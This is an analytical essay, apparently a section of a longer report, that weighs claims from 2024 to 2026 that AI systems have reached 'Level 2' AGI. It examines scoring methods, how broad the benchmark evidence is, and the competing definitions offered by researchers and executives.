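GPT-5's 57% means it earned 57 of 100 points, not that it ranks at the 57th percentile of any group. The standard is what a well-educated adult can usually do, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded the kind of specialist knowledge employers pay for. A system that scores 100% might therefore be bad at bookkeeping or translation. Another could miss many points and still do most skilled work well, since few office jobs depend on reaction time.

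The score of zero for storing new memories is more serious. Many tasks can be finished in one session, but people get better at most jobs by remembering their earlier mistakes.

A simple average hides such a zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one essential domain should not make up for failure in another, and replaces the average with a family of means:

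AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here *s* is the score in each of *n* domains, and *p* controls how much strong domains can compensate for weak ones. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For a system with scores of 90 and 10 in two domains, the three results are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's final score is the average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

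On this measure, GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's drops from 58%, the total Fourati used, to 24%. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This comparison is weak support because the two percentages measure different things.

Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its single zero, on memory storage. One zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number and gets 16%. Substituting 1% would have given about 39%. Fourati also simulates a model that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be three points higher, at 61%, but its coherence-based score would more than double, to about 55%.

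The coherence-based measure therefore suits definitions of AGI that require every basic ability. Level 2 requires competence at only *most* tasks, so a system can qualify despite a few severe weaknesses, unless they make it fail at many tasks. A lack of long-term memory might cause such widespread failure, but neither score measures how many tasks it affects.

### How broad is the evidence?

The results that put AI above the skilled median come from mathematics, self-contained coding, diagnosis in simulated cases and the exploration of new puzzles. These tasks are too varied for the underlying models to be called narrow, but all of them can be graded by a computer or an answer key. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Automatic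 grading makes a task easier to test and also easier to improve at, because developers can train models by rewarding correct answers.

A list of successes from these fields is therefore a biased sample of cognitive work. METR's two judgement tasks suggest that the bias favors the models, but they are far too few to estimate its size. Testing models on teaching a class, settling a dispute or editing a novel would measure breadth better than another mathematics benchmark, and would require skilled people both to do the tasks and to judge the results.

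Recruiting skilled adults is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Two attempts per task would still not locate the median, since two people chosen at random fall on opposite sides of it only half the time. Five people per task would include someone on each side about 94% of the time, but would need 8,000 hours for 50 tasks in a single field.

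## Who says the level has been reached, and who disagrees?

People who say that AGI has arrived rarely mention Level 2. How relevant their claims are to it depends on which people they compare the system with, on which tasks, and what share of those tasks it must succeed at.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3 in December 2024

Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, made an early claim just after the company released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model. He conceded that OpenAI had not built a system better than any human at any task, but he said o1 was "better than most humans at most tasks". Like the definition of Level 2, his claim refers to a share of people and a share of tasks. But "most humans" includes everyone who never learned the skill in question, so the claim could be true of a system that does bookkeeping worse than nearly every bookkeeper. Kazemi offered it as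 an opinion and did not list tasks on which anyone could check it.

Later that month OpenAI announced o3, which scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. Some observers called o3 AGI. François Chollet, who designed the test, thought the result was a breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

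Nearly everyone can attempt these puzzles without training, so ordinary people are a fair stand-in for skilled adults here. But results on one family of puzzles are weak evidence of what share of all cognitive tasks o3 could do. Chollet's criterion is also far stricter than "most", because failing a single kind of easy puzzle is enough to rule a system out as AGI.

### The *Nature* comment of February 2026

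Four scholars in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science made a fuller case. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that by reasonable standards it does. People credit one another with general intelligence based on conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they don't expect any one person to know everything. Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the same way.

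Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best language models had met the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

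The comment starts from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which is more demanding than Level 2's "most". But its argument compares models with individual people. Chen told Johnson that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. No individual would pass Level 2, so Chen and colleagues could be right about general intelligence even if no model has reached that level.

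Their second tier goes well beyond the median skilled adult in mathematics and some sciences, but they did not count the share of tasks on which models perform that well. Johnson also mentions a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. The test measures how convincingly a model imitates a person, which is one skill among many.

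### The replies to Chen and colleagues

Several critics objected to judging intelligence by behavior at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, revived an old counterexample, an enormous look-up table that contains a good answer to every possible typed question. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how to detect it, and accuses Chen and colleagues of begging questions. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* attacks their "functionalist" approach, which judges intelligence by outward performance.

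These objections matter less for Level 2, because Morris and colleagues chose to rate what a system can do and ignore how it does it. A look-up table that could match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would qualify.

Maudlin points out that what we should infer from a machine's answers depends on how it came to give them. If a person does well on 50 varied tasks, we can reasonably expect similar results on the next one. The same score is weaker evidence that a model will do well on a new task if its developers trained it on material very close to the test.

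Others criticized how Chen and colleagues define AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noted that they define AGI by what humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias toward humans. Level 2 avoids this problem because it excludes physical tasks. Will Conner, another commenter, argued that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals. Chen and colleagues compare their models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Level 2 avoids most of this dispute because Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, so a system that only answers questions could reach it.

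The most relevant reply for Level 2 is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the Italian researchers Quattrociocchi and Capraro and the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on close imitations. They cite medical studies in which models remained accurate even when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the cases.

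They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when told that the evidence was uncertain. This is a failure of metacognition, which Morris and colleagues included among the tasks for Level 2, so it would count against a model even if its average accuracy matched that of skilled raters.

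Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That estimate depends on how firms adopt AI, which is not part of the definition of Level 2. They also claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but their sources date from 2023, before reasoning models existed. They discount AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure. The Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026, is not obscure, though this strengthens the case only in mathematics.

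### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the "AGI era". He told reporters "I think we're there" but left it to readers to decide. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the company defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That definition doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

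Brockman was vaguer about the date in an interview published the next day, Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). 卜's Chinese summary of the interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, reports him as saying that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He was most specific about computer use. Astra can operate ordinary software directly, so developers no longer need to build a special connection for each program. This widens the range of tasks a model can attempt, but a rating also requires evidence of how well it does them.

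Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post did not mention that test. Huang's test, like Mustafa Suleyman's money-making test, covers a single project, though a much harder one, so a system could pass it through one good idea and be incompetent at most other work. The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could create such a company in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until someone builds one with AI.

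Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That incentive is a good reason to give Huang's word little weight, but it isn't evidence of what Astra can or can't do.

Marcus's own standard is also flawed as a test of Level 2, because a system could fail it and still be at that level. In response to Huang, he pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed. They would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, which many people can do, and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which is far beyond the median professional screenwriter.

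The research firm Forrester makes a similar complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, saying that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester agrees with Huang that AGI has arrived and calls it "competent", but that word comes from Forrester's own scale and is not a Level 2 rating.

AGI Society, a research organization, responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. It pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Its list includes the Marcus–Brundage tasks and the Levels of AGI, which it describes as a framework that separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its level of performance. The list also includes physical tests, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, that have no bearing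 on Level 2. The test most similar to Level 2 is probably the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for.

Much of the case for Astra is indirect. For the Turing test, AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It treated Astra's benchmark results as evidence on several proposed components of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly tested the model on others. One of those results is 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, but without scores from the relevant professionals, that could be above or below the median for skilled adults.

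The ARC Prize team does not claim that Astra is AGI either, according to a statement quoted in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an extremely ill-defined term.

### Shane Legg and Minimal AGI

Legg's opinion matters especially because he co-wrote the scale. Constantin reports that in September he told the *Financial Times* it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

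Shane Legg's forecasts concern a first stage he calls "Minimal AGI". Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a profile based on an archive of his public statements, traces his 50% estimate for Minimal AGI by 2028 back to 2009. He repeated it in a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected "full AGI" three to six years after Minimal AGI. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

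Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Frontier Voices describes it as the point at which an AI no longer fails in ways that would be surprising in a person. Legg proposes a two-stage test. The system must first pass every typical human cognitive task. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for weaknesses, and must find none. This is close to Chollet's 2024 criterion.

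Minimal AGI requires a lower standard of performance than Level 2, but across a wider range of tasks. An AI that drafts contracts, translates novels and audits accounts better than most professionals, but regularly loses track of who said what in a group conversation, might reach Level 2 but would not be a Minimal AGI. An AI that could do everything an ordinary person does, but no specialist work, would be a Minimal AGI but would probably fall short of Level 2. Legg's 50% estimate and his rejection of the September claims are about Minimal AGI, so the estimate is not a forecast for Level 2 and the rejection is not a rating of Astra on the 2023 scale.

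In a Twitter post, Legg defined AGI as a system that does better than the typical person at nearly every mental task people can ordinarily do. Marcus criticized this in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* as a subtle redefinition that lowers the standard and "dramatically moves the goal posts".

The DeepMind Institute uses a stricter definition, closer to what Legg calls full AGI, in a launch essay he signed with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika. The three directors wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and that they expected those gaps to close soon. The institute says its essays are not Google's official view, so the essay doesn't replace the 2023 scale.

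| Claim or definition | Compared with whom? | On which tasks? | What share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The median skilled adult in each task | Non-physical tasks | Most, with no number |
| Kazemi on o1 | Most humans | Not specified | Most |
| Chen and colleagues | Individual humans | Cognitive tasks | "Almost all" in the definition, but no count |
| Brockman on Astra | Humans, not specified further | Not specified | Not specified |
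| Huang in March 2026 | Nobody | Creating a $1 billion company | One task |
| Huang in September 2026 | Nobody | Not specified | Not specified |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | The typical person | Cognitive tasks people typically do | Virtually all |
| DeepMind Institute | The human brain | Every cognitive capability | All |

### Do failures at easy tasks rule out Level 2?

Those who deny that AGI has arrived often point to simple tasks that models do badly. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected Astra to fail at trivial tasks a child can do. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours".

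Failures at easy tasks are nearly enough to show that a system isn't a Minimal AGI. But under Level 2, failing at one easy task counts no more against a system than failing at one hard task, so uneven performance alone can't rule out Level 2.

Failures at easy tasks matter more if the missing ability is part of many other tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each of which requires the model to keep track of what it has already done. If it manages this 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete the job only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). A weakness that looks trivial on its own could then put the model below the median skilled adult in much office work. Halperin's playlists may be an example, although one person's afternoon with an older model is weak evidence.

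Lists of failures are also a biased sample, because people who search for a model's weaknesses pick the tasks most likely to expose them. Developers likewise prefer to advertise the benchmarks on which their model does best. Neither selection can show what share of cognitive tasks a system can do.

A random sample of tasks could help show whether a system has reached Level 2. If someone drew 100 tasks at random from the cognitive work people do, and a system did at least as well as the median skilled adult on 65 of them, it would probably meet that standard on between 55% and 74% of all such tasks. That would be enough if Level 2 requires a simple majority of tasks, but far too little if it requires 90%. Neither those who say the level has been reached nor their critics have offered such a sample.

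Another argument for the claimants is that critics demand too much. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person. Since no individual is competent in most skilled fields, this is an objection to Level 2's definition. Anyone who accepts it has reason to use a different definition, but not to think that a model has reached Level 2.

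### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that whether AGI has been reached matters less than people think, because no capability threshold will suddenly change the economy or society. AI has its effects as people build products with it and change how they work, which can take decades, whereas a nuclear explosion was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. They therefore think businesses and governments can learn little about what to do from a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

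This contradicts the prediction by Morris and colleagues that Level 2 "may precipitate rapid societal change". It is compatible with the scale itself, which has several stages and separates what a system can do from how widely people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a model had reached Level 2 and still deny that anything in particular would follow. Similarly, 吴 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend smoothly into existing growth, so that people may be unable to find a turning point even in hindsight.

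Halperin has suggested looking for signs of AGI in financial markets. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to push growth to 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%, but they are far lower. However, this is a test for explosive growth, and a system could match median skilled adults without causing it, especially if it were expensive to run or firms were slow to adopt it.

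*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, proposes a more modest remedy in which people declare their definition before anyone judges a claim. They could still choose an easy definition, but Huang would have had to say in September whether he still meant a billion-dollar company. Marcus would have had to choose between his ten tasks and the AGI Score from *A Definition of AGI*, which he also helped develop.
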